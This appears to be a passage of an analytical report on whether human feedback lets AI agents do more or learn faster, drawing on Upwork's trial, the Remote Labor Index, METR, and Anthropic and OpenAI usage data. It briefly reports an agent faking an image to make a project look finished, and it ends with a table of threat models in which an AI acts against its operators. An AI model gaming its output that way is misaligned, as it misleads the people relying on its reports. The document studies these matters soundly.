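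In the first experiment, the lives differed in who judged the attempts. The scores are out of 100 on tasks held back from training.

| Judge of what the model should learn | Average score after 14 days |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after reading the user's reaction | 23.1 |
| No learning | 14.2 |

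The models that judged themselves improved quickly and then declined. In the year-long version, models that also read the users' reactions reached an average of 52 around day 6, fell back to their starting level by day 14 and finished the year at 5. The one model that learned from true outcomes for a year finished at 61.

Kongsilp then made the simulated users behave more like people and used a separate, fixed network to interpret their reactions. Some users who had received nothing useful thanked the model warmly for trying and left. The network misread several of these messages as praise. Three of the five models learned from these misread failures on the first night and soon bought almost nothing.

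An improved network accepted an attempt only after a clear verdict on the result. With it, four of five models kept scores of 53 to 60 for two weeks. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of the attempts they had learned from were real successes. These models received only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for models that learned from the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few lessons caused the decline.

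Reading users' reactions carefully can't help when the users don't know the outcome. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see the database that the agent was supposed to change, so they often thanked it for work it hadn't done. The agent had failed in 80% of the conversations that the network accepted. Training on those conversations cut the success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 23% to 4%. Training only on true successes, most of which came from one type of task, also lowered the rate, to 13%. Some of the damage therefore came from unbalanced training data rather than misleading thanks.

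The models in this study were tiny, all the users were simulated, and the main skill to learn in the shop was completing a purchase, so the results are a poor guide to how quickly a large coding agent would deteriorate. Kongsilp's system also deployed each night's model without testing it first, whereas Cursor tests every new version before release. Such a test should have caught the collapses on the first night, though a slow decline is easier to miss.

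Cursor also has the advantage of seeing what people do with the code. Kongsilp recommends this kind of signal because a customer who gives up doesn't buy anything, even if they stay polite. Praise was also rare in WildChat, so real users' politeness may mislead a model less often than the simulated users' did.

### Acceptance is not correctness

People's actions can also mislead. If the engineer's test data had contained no two customers with the same email address, the tests would have passed, the engineer would have kept the code, and the record would have counted as a success until two real customers shared an address. Dong and colleagues see a similar problem in code that works but is only a quick fix. They expect that as models improve, it will become harder to ensure that what the user kept is the best answer and not a temporary compromise.

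This problem probably grows with the length of the job. A developer can judge a one-line completion in seconds, but few people will check every choice in a day's worth of code. On a long job, the user is more like the customer who can't see the database. The feedback would then be least reliable on long tasks, where the claim about faster progress depends on it most.

Some users may also give bad feedback on purpose. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method doesn't distinguish honest feedback from manipulation, and that people could gradually steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

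### What companies may train on

Developers also need permission to use the records. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company trains on prompts, suggestions and code snippets from individual accounts using Copilot, its coding assistant, unless the user opts out. The snippets may come from work in a private repository, but GitHub doesn't train on the repository's stored contents. GitHub excludes all data from enterprise and organisation accounts.

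When a user turns off a setting called Privacy Mode, Cursor may train on prompts, editor actions and code, according to the terms recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' policies. Cursor's privacy policy of October 2026, also recorded by ConductAtlas, rules out training on users' inputs and the model's suggestions except in certain cases, such as when the user has explicitly agreed. An undated thread on Cursor's forum, *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*, quotes the company as saying that more than half of its users have Privacy Mode on.

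These rules still leave a lot of data, but they probably remove much of the most useful part. Long, valuable jobs such as the invoice system mostly belong to companies, and GitHub can't train on jobs done through its business accounts. A company could use its own records to adapt a model for itself, and Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. But this would improve one customer's agent without necessarily raising the autonomous limit of the next general model.

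### Corrections and long tasks

The largest known use of such records is in Grok 4.5, which Cursor and the AI developer SpaceXAI trained together. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its release in July, and Cursor became part of SpaceX the following month. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. The model can handle long and difficult tasks, which might seem to show that occasional help makes AI improve faster than autonomous tests suggest.

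But corrections are only part of that data, and their share is unknown. The data also shows the model existing software and how agents use their tools. Cursor hasn't published results for a version trained without the interactions. The company also used reinforcement learning on problems designed to be too hard for even the leading models. Engineers specified each problem and how to check a solution, and large groups of agents then built and tested the training environments. The improvement on long tasks could have come from the human guidance that went into choosing these problems and writing the checkers.

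Cursor's other models provide similar evidence. Composer 2.5 learned from rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes a single final score even less informative. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company addresses this by inserting a short hint at the point where the agent went wrong, then training the model to behave the same way without the hint. For example, if the agent called a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the available tools.

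This applies the revised-answer route to one step of a long job, and it is the training method that best matches the engineer's correction. However, Cursor says it constructs the hints itself and doesn't mention taking them from users. Its examples concern faulty tool calls, coding style and communication, which are smaller matters than a wrong design decision. The company also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. The program's tests check the result, so nobody needs to correct the model during the task.

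For Grok 4.6, which focuses on long-running agents, the company had Grok 4.5 produce new example attempts and used other models to filter out the bad ones. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* also lists a wide range of reinforcement learning tasks, but doesn't mention corrections from users. So a company with an unusually large supply of corrections attributes its progress on long tasks mainly to other things.

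Jackson and colleagues gave one reason for this when they described Composer's five-hour cycle. Most interactions were still short, and feedback on an edit arrived within an hour. They expected agents to work alone for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. They thought this would make feedback rarer but clearer, because users would be judging a finished result. Cursor was still adapting its training to this kind of feedback.

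No public result yet shows that training on users' corrections lets models complete longer tasks on their own. The experiments above measured accepted completions, edits that users kept, chat answers and short reasoning problems, and most of the gains were small or had other possible causes. Cursor has the data to test this directly by training two copies of an agent in the same way, except that only one learns from users' corrections, and then giving both day-long jobs with no help.

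## Trials of agents with and without human feedback

Testing whether human help lets an agent do jobs it can't do alone is easier than testing whether a model learns from that help, because the first test requires no training. An agent does a job alone, an expert comments on the result, and the agent tries again. Upwork, an online marketplace where companies hire freelancers, ran a trial like this in 2025.

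### Feedback on 322 small jobs

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 322 jobs that clients had posted on Upwork and paid freelancers to complete. Upwork presents the results as its Human+Agent Productivity Index. The trial had four steps.

1. A freelancer who knows the field turns the job post into 5 to 20 criteria. For a list of sales contacts, for example, one criterion is that every company has its headquarters in the United States.
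2. An agent does the job.
3. A freelancer passes or fails the work on each criterion and explains why. The job counts as complete only if it meets every criterion labelled critical or important.
4. If the job fails, the agent gets its own work back with the comments and tries again. Each round of feedback takes the freelancer about 20 minutes.

The jobs were deliberately easy. According to Upwork, 90% of them paid between $10 and $200. Rabinovich (2025), in *Upwork's New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost*, says that such simple jobs account for less than 6% of the money that passes through the marketplace. The criteria also don't cover tone or style, so a client might still reject some of the work counted as complete.

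| Model | Complete alone | Complete after feedback | Jobs gained | Relative gain | Share of retried jobs that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 37 | 29% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 40 | 63% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 45 | 71% | 19% |

Upwork's headline figure, an increase of "up to 70%", is GPT-5's relative gain; the absolute gain was 14 percentage points. Upwork makes its money from clients who hire people, so it has an interest in the conclusion that agents need human help. The company promised to update the index, but in August 2026 its page still showed only these first results.

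Claude Sonnet 4 completed more jobs on its own than either of the other models did with an expert's help. A client using GPT-5 would have gained 20 points by switching to Claude and 14 by paying for feedback.

The results by type of job vary a lot. The table gives the percentage of jobs completed before and after feedback.

| Type of job | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
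| Web, mobile and software | 68 → 84 | 58 → 74 | 53 → 63 |
| Data science and analytics | 64 → 93 | 57 → 57 | 50 → 57 |
| Engineering and architecture | 56 → 60 | 33 → 56 | 30 → 51 |
| Writing | 51 → 61 | 4 → 16 | 14 → 31 |
| Sales and marketing | 32 → 47 | 17 → 31 | 7 → 24 |
| Accounting and consulting | 31 → 42 | 15 → 24 | 21 → 31 |
| Administrative support | 21 → 27 | 6 → 15 | 6 → 18 |
| Translation | 17 → 33 | 25 → 42 | 8 → 17 |

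Claude's rise from 64% to 93% on data science is the most impressive result, but there were only 14 such jobs, and Claude completed 13 with feedback and 9 without it. Gemini gained nothing on the same jobs. The 91 engineering jobs are a better guide. On those, Gemini with feedback matched the level Claude had reached alone, GPT-5 came close to it, and Claude gained little.

Each round of feedback was brief, but only about one retried job in five then passed. Each extra completed job therefore took four to six rounds, or roughly an hour and a half to two hours of an expert's time. At $30 an hour, that costs about $45 to $55 for a job that may have paid $10.

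### What the second score mixes together

An agent that succeeds on its second attempt, after expert feedback, may have needed the expert's knowledge, or only to be told that its first attempt wasn't good enough, or only another try. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give the agents a second attempt without feedback, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Luck on a second attempt could plausibly account for most of the gain in Upwork's trial, where 18 to 23% of the retried jobs passed. METR's tasks of one and a half to three hours allow a rough estimate of how often a retry without feedback would succeed. They split about evenly into tasks GPT-5 always passed, always failed and sometimes passed. If it passes the mixed third half the time, it fails half of all tasks on the first attempt, and a third of those failures are on mixed tasks. A second attempt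 without feedback would pass half of that third, or about 17% of the failures. The two sets of tasks differ, so this doesn't show that the feedback was useless.

Scores in the trial could also only go up, because the agents retried only failed jobs and feedback couldn't spoil work that was already good. If a freelancer marked a job too harshly the first time and more fairly the second, the higher mark counted as a success for human help. Yi and colleagues didn't measure how often two freelancers would have agreed.

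Other features of the trial may have made help look less useful than it is. The agents were simple and had no web access. One of the sample jobs is to collect bank listings from a website, and an expert's comments can't make up for the missing access. GPT-5 also retried only about nine in ten of its failed jobs, and Claude about eight in ten. In the procedure Yi and colleagues describe, the agent has the expert's criteria from the start, so the score for the agent "alone" already includes some help, since few clients would write such a checklist.

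A better trial would divide the failed jobs at random among five groups and give each group a little more than the one before.

| What the agent gets before its second attempt | What the difference from the previous group measures |
|---|---|
| The original job again, with nothing else | – |
| Its first attempt and the news that it failed | Knowing that the work was not good enough |
| A list of the failed criteria as well | Knowing where the faults are |
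| Another AI model's comments as well | Advice that needs no person |
| An expert's comments instead of the model's | What the expert knows and the model doesn't |

The freelancers who grade the second attempts shouldn't know which group a job belongs to. The success rate in the first group would show how much another try helps. Even that group would depend on a person, because somebody had to identify the failed jobs. A fully automatic system would have to repeat every job and choose between the two versions itself, so the trial would need another group that does this.

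The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* provides some evidence on the fourth row. It describes tests on harder freelance projects in which a second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center says this improved the results but doesn't say by how much. So a model can supply part of what Upwork's freelancers did.

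Models are much worse at deciding whether to accept a finished project. The Center built an automatic judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models' work, but the judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had accepted only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a redesigned bathroom with an image generator, and only someone who opened the 3D model would notice. On work like this, a person may help an agent most by telling it that it hasn't finished.

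### Help as a head start

A gain of 14 points is easier to relate to the pace of AI progress if it is expressed as time. The head start that help provides is the time between one model reaching a score with help and a newer model reaching the same score alone.

Human help gave two of Upwork's three models no head start over models working alone. GPT-5, released in August 2025, completed 33.5% of the jobs with help, less than the 39.8% that Claude Sonnet 4, released in May, completed alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro with help also did worse than Claude without it. Claude completed 51.2% with help, but it is not yet known whether that was a head start, because nobody has published results for newer models on the same jobs.

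The Remote Labor Index gives an indirect estimate. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it to measure how much paid remote work agents can do from start to finish. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it consists of 240 projects by Upwork freelancers, such as architectural plans, animations and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Three reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. GPT-5 passed on 1.67% of projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.83%, compared with about 20% each on Upwork's simpler jobs.

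The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8%, by Claude Fable 5, in July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 41.3% for the model of that name, which *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) dates to 9 November 2026. The best score therefore doubled about four times in just over a year, or about once every three months. The latest jump depends on a single model, since the next best score on Anthropic's list is 21.3%, for Claude Opus 5.5. Using that score instead gives a doubling time of about four months.

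If help multiplies a model's score by $r$ and unaided scores double every $d$ months, the head start is

$$h = d \log_2 r$$

Nobody has tested human feedback on the Remote Labor Index, so $r$ has to come from Upwork's trial. The answer depends heavily on how the gain from feedback carries over to harder work.

| Assumed effect of one round of feedback | Best score of October 2025 with help | Head start |
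|---|---|---|
| Same relative gain as Claude Sonnet 4 (29%) | 3.2% | About 1 month |
| Same relative gain as GPT-5 (71%) | 4.3% | A little over 2 months |
| Three times as many successes | 7.5% | Nearly 5 months |
| Success on 19% of failed projects | 21% | 9 to 12 months |

The first three rows use a doubling time of three months. The last row uses the published scores, in which the best unaided score was below 21% in July 2026 and above 21% by November.

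The third row is probably the most realistic. In the two types of job where GPT-5 did worst alone, administrative support and sales, feedback roughly tripled its completion rate. The last row assumes that feedback can fix failed projects of a day or more as easily as failed $50 jobs. That may be true of some projects. Of the failures that Scale Labs analysed, 36% involved incomplete work and 18% involved faulty or wrong files, which a short comment might fix. But 46% involved poor quality, such as childlike drawings, and pointing this out won't much help an agent that can't draw well.

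These figures compare the effect of help with that of everything else that improved over the same period, including agents' tools and budgets as well as the models. For the July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a full desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50 to $150 (originally $30), as well as the reviewing agent. With the original agent harness and budget, unaided scores would presumably have risen more slowly, and the head start from help would look longer.

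A five-month head start from human help would support the claim that agents can do more with help than autonomous tests suggest, but would not by itself support the claim that they improve faster. If every new model gains about the same from help, scores with help stay five months ahead of scores without it, and both rise at the same speed. Scores with help rise faster only if newer models gain more from it than older ones did. If unaided progress speeds up, the same gain from help equals fewer months of progress.

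The Remote Labor Index leaves out some of the work where people's help should matter most. It excludes projects that require talking to the client, and every project comes with a complete brief. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that tasks this self-contained can't show whether AI could take over a whole profession. Epoch AI, where they work, tests models on its own staff's tasks, and the models have to gather the background themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models scored 65% on average in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither of those newer models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A colleague's comments might help an agent that gets about two thirds of a task right, but the published scores are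 for models working alone.

The Center for AI Safety also found that success rates on the index didn't fall as projects took people longer, and if anything rose slightly. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some jobs that take a person hours. This makes it less clear that help matters most on long tasks, and it means that a head start on the index can't be converted into a longer time horizon.

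### When people and AI do worse together

Help can also make results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone but scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two was better alone.

The result depended on whether the people or the AI performed better to begin with. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, because people overruled the AI when it was right. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%, because people who knew more than the AI could tell when to trust it. If this pattern holds for agents, a supervisor's help becomes less valuable as agents overtake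 the supervisor, and may eventually make results worse.

Upwork's trial looks less favourable by this standard. Freelancers alone were the better of the two, having successfully completed all 322 jobs, while the best combination of person and agent completed only 51%. But the relevant comparison for an agent's reach is with the agent alone, and the person's help improved its results.

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023. In most of them, a person saw the AI's recommendation and then made a decision, which is quite unlike supervising an agent. In the few where people and AI created something together, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better on average than the better of the two alone, though the difference was within the margin of error. Commenting on an agent's work and letting it revise is closer to these joint creation tasks.

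METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured uplift (how much faster people work with AI than without it). Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and the trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

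This is consistent with Upwork's results, because an agent can get more done with a person's help even when the person would have finished sooner alone. It also shows that steering an AI takes time that the person may not notice. The engineer who corrects the invoice agent in one sentence first has to read the log and find the mistake. Near misses are worth correcting only if finding and correcting the mistake takes less time than doing the job oneself.

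Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though the uncertainty range for both estimates included no effect. METR thought the real speed-up was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but the follow-up doesn't show how large the benefit has become.

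## Usage records and case reports of people steering agents

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures from their own logs on how often people step in when agents do real work, which trials on a few hundred tasks can't show. The logs cover the companies' own staff and, in Anthropic's case, hundreds of thousands of customer sessions. They show that people still steer agents through much of the longer work, but are poor evidence of how much the agents needed it.

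### Interventions on half-day tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its research staff used coding agents up to August 2026. Over the last six months of records, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need a lot of human steering to succeed, especially on more complex work.

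An AI agent estimated how long a person would need for each task, which OpenAI used as a stand-in for difficulty, and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose true outcome it could find. Fortune (2026) reported the four to eight hours as the time the agents took, but that range is the estimate for a person, and an agent may finish much sooner.

These choices limit what the figure can show. It also counts one intervention the same as ten. METR times professionals on its tasks, while OpenAI uses a model to estimate task length, so a six-hour task may not mean the same thing in both. Agents can probably check their own work best on tasks with a clear outcome, so people may have to steer more on the tasks that OpenAI left out.

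The figure still gives a rough range for how much help extended what the agents could do. If all those interventions were necessary, the agents would have completed fewer than half as many of these tasks alone, so help at least doubled the number they completed. If none was necessary, help added nothing. At the recent pace of the Remote Labor Index, a doubling would be a head start of only about three months.

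OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so someone who keeps four agents busy all day has a ratio of four, whatever the agents produce. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times the running time yields 3.1 times the scientific output.

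The ratio limits how closely people can supervise agents. Even if the staff only watched agents, one at a time, they would have about 19 minutes for each hour that an agent runs. The staff include managers and people who build infrastructure, and all of them have other work, so human help at OpenAI has necessarily become occasional.

### Fewer interventions as success rises

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how the company's own staff used Claude Code, its coding agent. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of complexity and judged whether each succeeded. The doubling applies to the top level, but the interventions appear to be averaged over all sessions, so the hardest tasks may not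 have needed less help.

Better models, a better agent harness and more practised staff could each have contributed to the decline in interventions. Whatever the cause, the decline appears to conflict with the rate link, which requires newer models to gain more from help than older ones did. Fewer interventions suggest that they gain less, unless each remaining intervention has become more valuable.

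The continued steering at OpenAI doesn't contradict this, because people give better agents longer jobs. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the share of individual users who asked Codex, its coding agent, for something that would take a person more than an hour rose to 70.2% between December 2025 and May 2026. The share who asked for more than eight hours' work grew fastest, from a low base. An engineer whose agent no longer needs a hint on the invoice job may now be correcting it on a job three times as long. The near misses now happen on longer jobs, so the number of interventions could stay the same for years while models improve a great deal.

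Many interventions also aren't the kind of help the claim requires. Anthropic had Claude categorize users' reasons for interrupting it on 500,000 occasions.

| Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The person had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| The person wanted to do the next step | 7% |
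| The requirements had changed | 5% |

Only the first row, which covers about a third of interruptions, resembles the engineer's sentence about account numbers. If OpenAI's researchers step in for similar reasons, a good part of the steering on half-day tasks had little to do with the agent's abilities.

People also help by answering questions. As tasks get more complex, Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and on the most complex tasks it asks more than twice as often as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, is to offer a choice between approaches. An invoice agent that asked "email address or account number?" at the start would have avoided the mistake. In an unassisted evaluation, the agent has nobody to ask, so the result may underrate a model that is good at noticing when to ask.

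### Turn length and the deployment overhang

Anthropic also concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Apart from the figures on its own staff, the main evidence is turn length. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has barely changed. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

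The longest turns lengthened smoothly, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. If capability alone had set their length, each release should have produced a jump. Anthropic thinks growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. If so, the existing models could have worked alone for longer than people had been letting them.

Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours isn't comparable with these 45 minutes, so the gap between them doesn't measure the size of the overhang. The horizon measures the difficulty of test tasks, whereas turn length is elapsed time, which also depends on the speed of the model and the user's computer.

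Suppose rebuilding the invoice software would take an engineer a day, and an agent does it in 40 minutes, stopping once halfway to ask a question. METR would treat this as an eight-hour task, while Anthropic's records would show two 20-minute turns. A newer model that works twice as fast and asks nothing would finish in one 20-minute turn, so the turn length would stay the same even though the agent now does the whole job alone.

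How people supervise also changes with practice. Newer users let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have stopped checking every action and started watching for trouble.

By "overhang," Anthropic means that agents do less in practice than tests of unaided models show they can do. The claim about human help is the opposite, that such tests understate what agents get done in practice. Both could be true of the same agent. Its user might insist on checking a four-hour job that the agent would have finished alone, while nobody has thought of giving it a ten-hour job that it would fail alone but finish with one sentence of help.

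### Who makes the decisions

People also guide agents through ordinary requests, which counts of interruptions miss. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to measure all of this guidance, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

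Some of the 70% of planning that the study attributes to people is simply the assignment, because the share covers the whole session, including the first message. Every test also has instructions that fix the goal and the standard of success, so the figure doesn't mean that agents need people for 70% of the planning. The choice of a customer key shows a different difficulty. It looks like a detail of execution, which people usually leave to the agent, but it is a design decision that everything else depends on.

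The study also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never programmed but knows which rules a script must enforce would rate as an expert. The strictest measure of success required hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. Sessions with novices met it 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Deep expertise added little beyond a reasonable knowledge of the subject.

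Sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or user complaints, come closest to near misses. Novices still reached verified success in 4% of their troubled sessions, and experts in 15%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of theirs, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Knowing the subject evidently helps people get an agent to recover, though even experts usually did not reach verified success.

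These rates compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separate software workers from other users. Before any adjustment, each message from an expert set off 12 actions by Claude and each message from a novice set off five, a difference of 140%. After a similar adjustment, each step up the scale added 9% to the number of actions per message, or about 41% from bottom to top. Most of the raw difference therefore came from what experts worked on and other features of their sessions.

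The adjustments don't correct for the classifiers having judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was what users asked Claude to verify, but asking for tests also produces the evidence that verified success requires. Another sign was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so some users may have looked more expert because their corrections worked. Requests for tests are less likely to distort the looser measure, at least partial success, and novices still did worse on it, at 77% against 91 to 92%.

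Anthropic suggests watching whether the advantage of expertise shrinks. If it does, models may be starting to supply the judgement that users now bring. That would suggest models had learned what people used to tell them, though not necessarily from people's corrections.

### The selection problem

People choose when to step in, and they do so more often when a job is hard or going badly. Jobs with interventions therefore differ from jobs without them in ways that also affect success.

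| | Success without help | Success with help | Jobs on which someone steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy jobs | 90% | 100% | 10 |
| 100 hard jobs | 20% | 50% | 80 |

Help improves the odds of success on both kinds of job. But in the company's log, 50 of the 90 jobs with help would be successes (56%), compared with 85 of the 110 without it (77%). Someone who read only the log would conclude that help from engineers makes success less likely.

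The log would also mislead because 25 of the 50 helped successes, nine on easy jobs and 16 on hard ones, would have happened without help. A figure like OpenAI's, the share of successes with at least one intervention, counts all 50. Without help, the agents would have completed 110 jobs instead of 135, so help increased the number of completed jobs by 23%. That increase can't be calculated from the log alone, because nobody observes how the 90 helped jobs would have turned out without help.

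The bias can also make help look better than it is, if engineers step in only when they see an easy fix and abandon the hopeless jobs. People also have more time to intervene in a long session than in one that fails in the first minute.

In Anthropic's data, whether people intervene more on harder tasks depends on the measure. People interrupt Claude Code more often as tasks become more complex, and Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder work. Among agents that other companies have built on Claude, however, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Both percentages are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

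Comparing similar jobs, as Anthropic did for expertise, reduces the bias but doesn't remove the part caused by information that was available to the person and not to the classifier. An engineer steps in because the log looks wrong, and two jobs with the same description can have very different logs. Assigning help at random in a trial would remove the bias.

Developers could also get close to an answer without withholding help from anyone, by saving the agent's state just before an intervention, running several copies from that point without the person's message and counting how many finish. The *InT* experiment did much the same with mathematics problems. This would be harder on real work, because the developer has to restore files and services to their earlier state and needs a way to check the result. But it would show directly how many of the interventions in those half-day tasks the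 agent needed in order to finish.

### Two cases from mathematics

Individual cases give more detail about what a person contributes. In autumn 2026, AI produced two sets of mathematical results, one with extensive human direction and the other with very little.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. All of Rubinstein's checks finished without errors.

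On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) write in *On mass-produced math* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems.

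| | Riemann hypothesis | OpenAI's manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | One | About 4,000 |
| Outcome | Full proof | Results on 372, of which 63% are full solutions and 27% cover special cases |
| Guidance after the first prompt | Weeks of direction from a specialist | None for most results |
| Complete proof in Lean | Yes | For 42% |
| Comparison that is missing | The same model without Alpöge | The failed problems with a hint |

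Alpöge mainly chose the direction. Two quite different ideas had worked together in a toy version of the problem, and Alpöge steered the work towards a setting in the real problem that resembled the toy version. Claude then supplied much of the technical argument, partly in a branch of number theory that Alpöge knew less well, and outpaced Alpöge towards the end. Alpöge published the proof before mastering all the mathematics around it.

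Unlike the engineer in the invoice job, Alpöge had no right answer to correct Claude against, because nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The case suggests that a person can help an agent do more even when the agent has better technique, as long as the person has information the agent lacks. The robot experiment in which the guiding model couldn't insert the plug itself but had the socket's rough location suggests the same.

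A single success with help can't show whether Claude needed the guidance, or how it would have done alone or with a less expert guide. Alpöge suspects that some of the choices in the argument were poor and expects much shorter proofs to follow. Some of the inspiration also came from AI, since Alpöge recognised a simpler form of the method in one of OpenAI's results.

OpenAI's results are better evidence that agents can do without guidance on at least some problems. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems it attempted and fully solved about 6%, usually without anyone correcting it along the way. People still chose the problems and wrote the prompts, which can contain hints. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check the other prompts for hints. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) objected that the company had explained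 neither its procedure nor the model's training.

The roughly 3,600 problems the model failed to solve are the most relevant to the claim about human help. Presumably a mathematician's suggestion would have turned some of these failures into proofs, but we can't tell how many from a release that includes only successes. If OpenAI had specialists spend an hour on each of a few hundred of these problems, chosen at random, it would learn more about how far human help extends what the model can solve than it can from either set of results.

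One of OpenAI's papers proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, ruling out zeros of the zeta function with a real part above 7/8. This result is the closest match in difficulty between the two cases. However, OpenAI says it didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean it used far more computing. The result is therefore an exception to the single-prompt rule and doesn't show that one prompt is enough for a problem this difficult.

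Neither Alpöge's account nor OpenAI's announcement mentions using the sessions for training, so both cases are evidence only about what the agents can achieve. If the companies wanted to train on such work, the unaided proofs would be easier to use. An unaided proof that passes the check in Lean is a verified success on the original task, and it contains no messages from a mathematician that would have to be removed before a model could learn from it.

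## What safety evaluations and threat models assume about human help

AI developers decide which precautions a model needs partly by testing what it can do. Most of these tests are unassisted evaluations, in which a near miss counts as a failure. Whether this matters for safety depends on the threat model, an account of how an AI system could lead to serious harm. In some threat models a person wants the AI to succeed, and in others people would stop it if they noticed.

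### Where a helper belongs

| Threat | People involved | Do they help the model? | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as building a weapon | An attacker | Yes, as far as their knowledge allows | Model and person together; model alone for attacks on a large scale |
| An AI acting against its operators | The operators | Not knowingly | Model alone, with ordinary help on its official task |
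| AI speeding up AI research | The developer's researchers | Yes, and they are experts | Model and researchers together, or the pace of progress itself |

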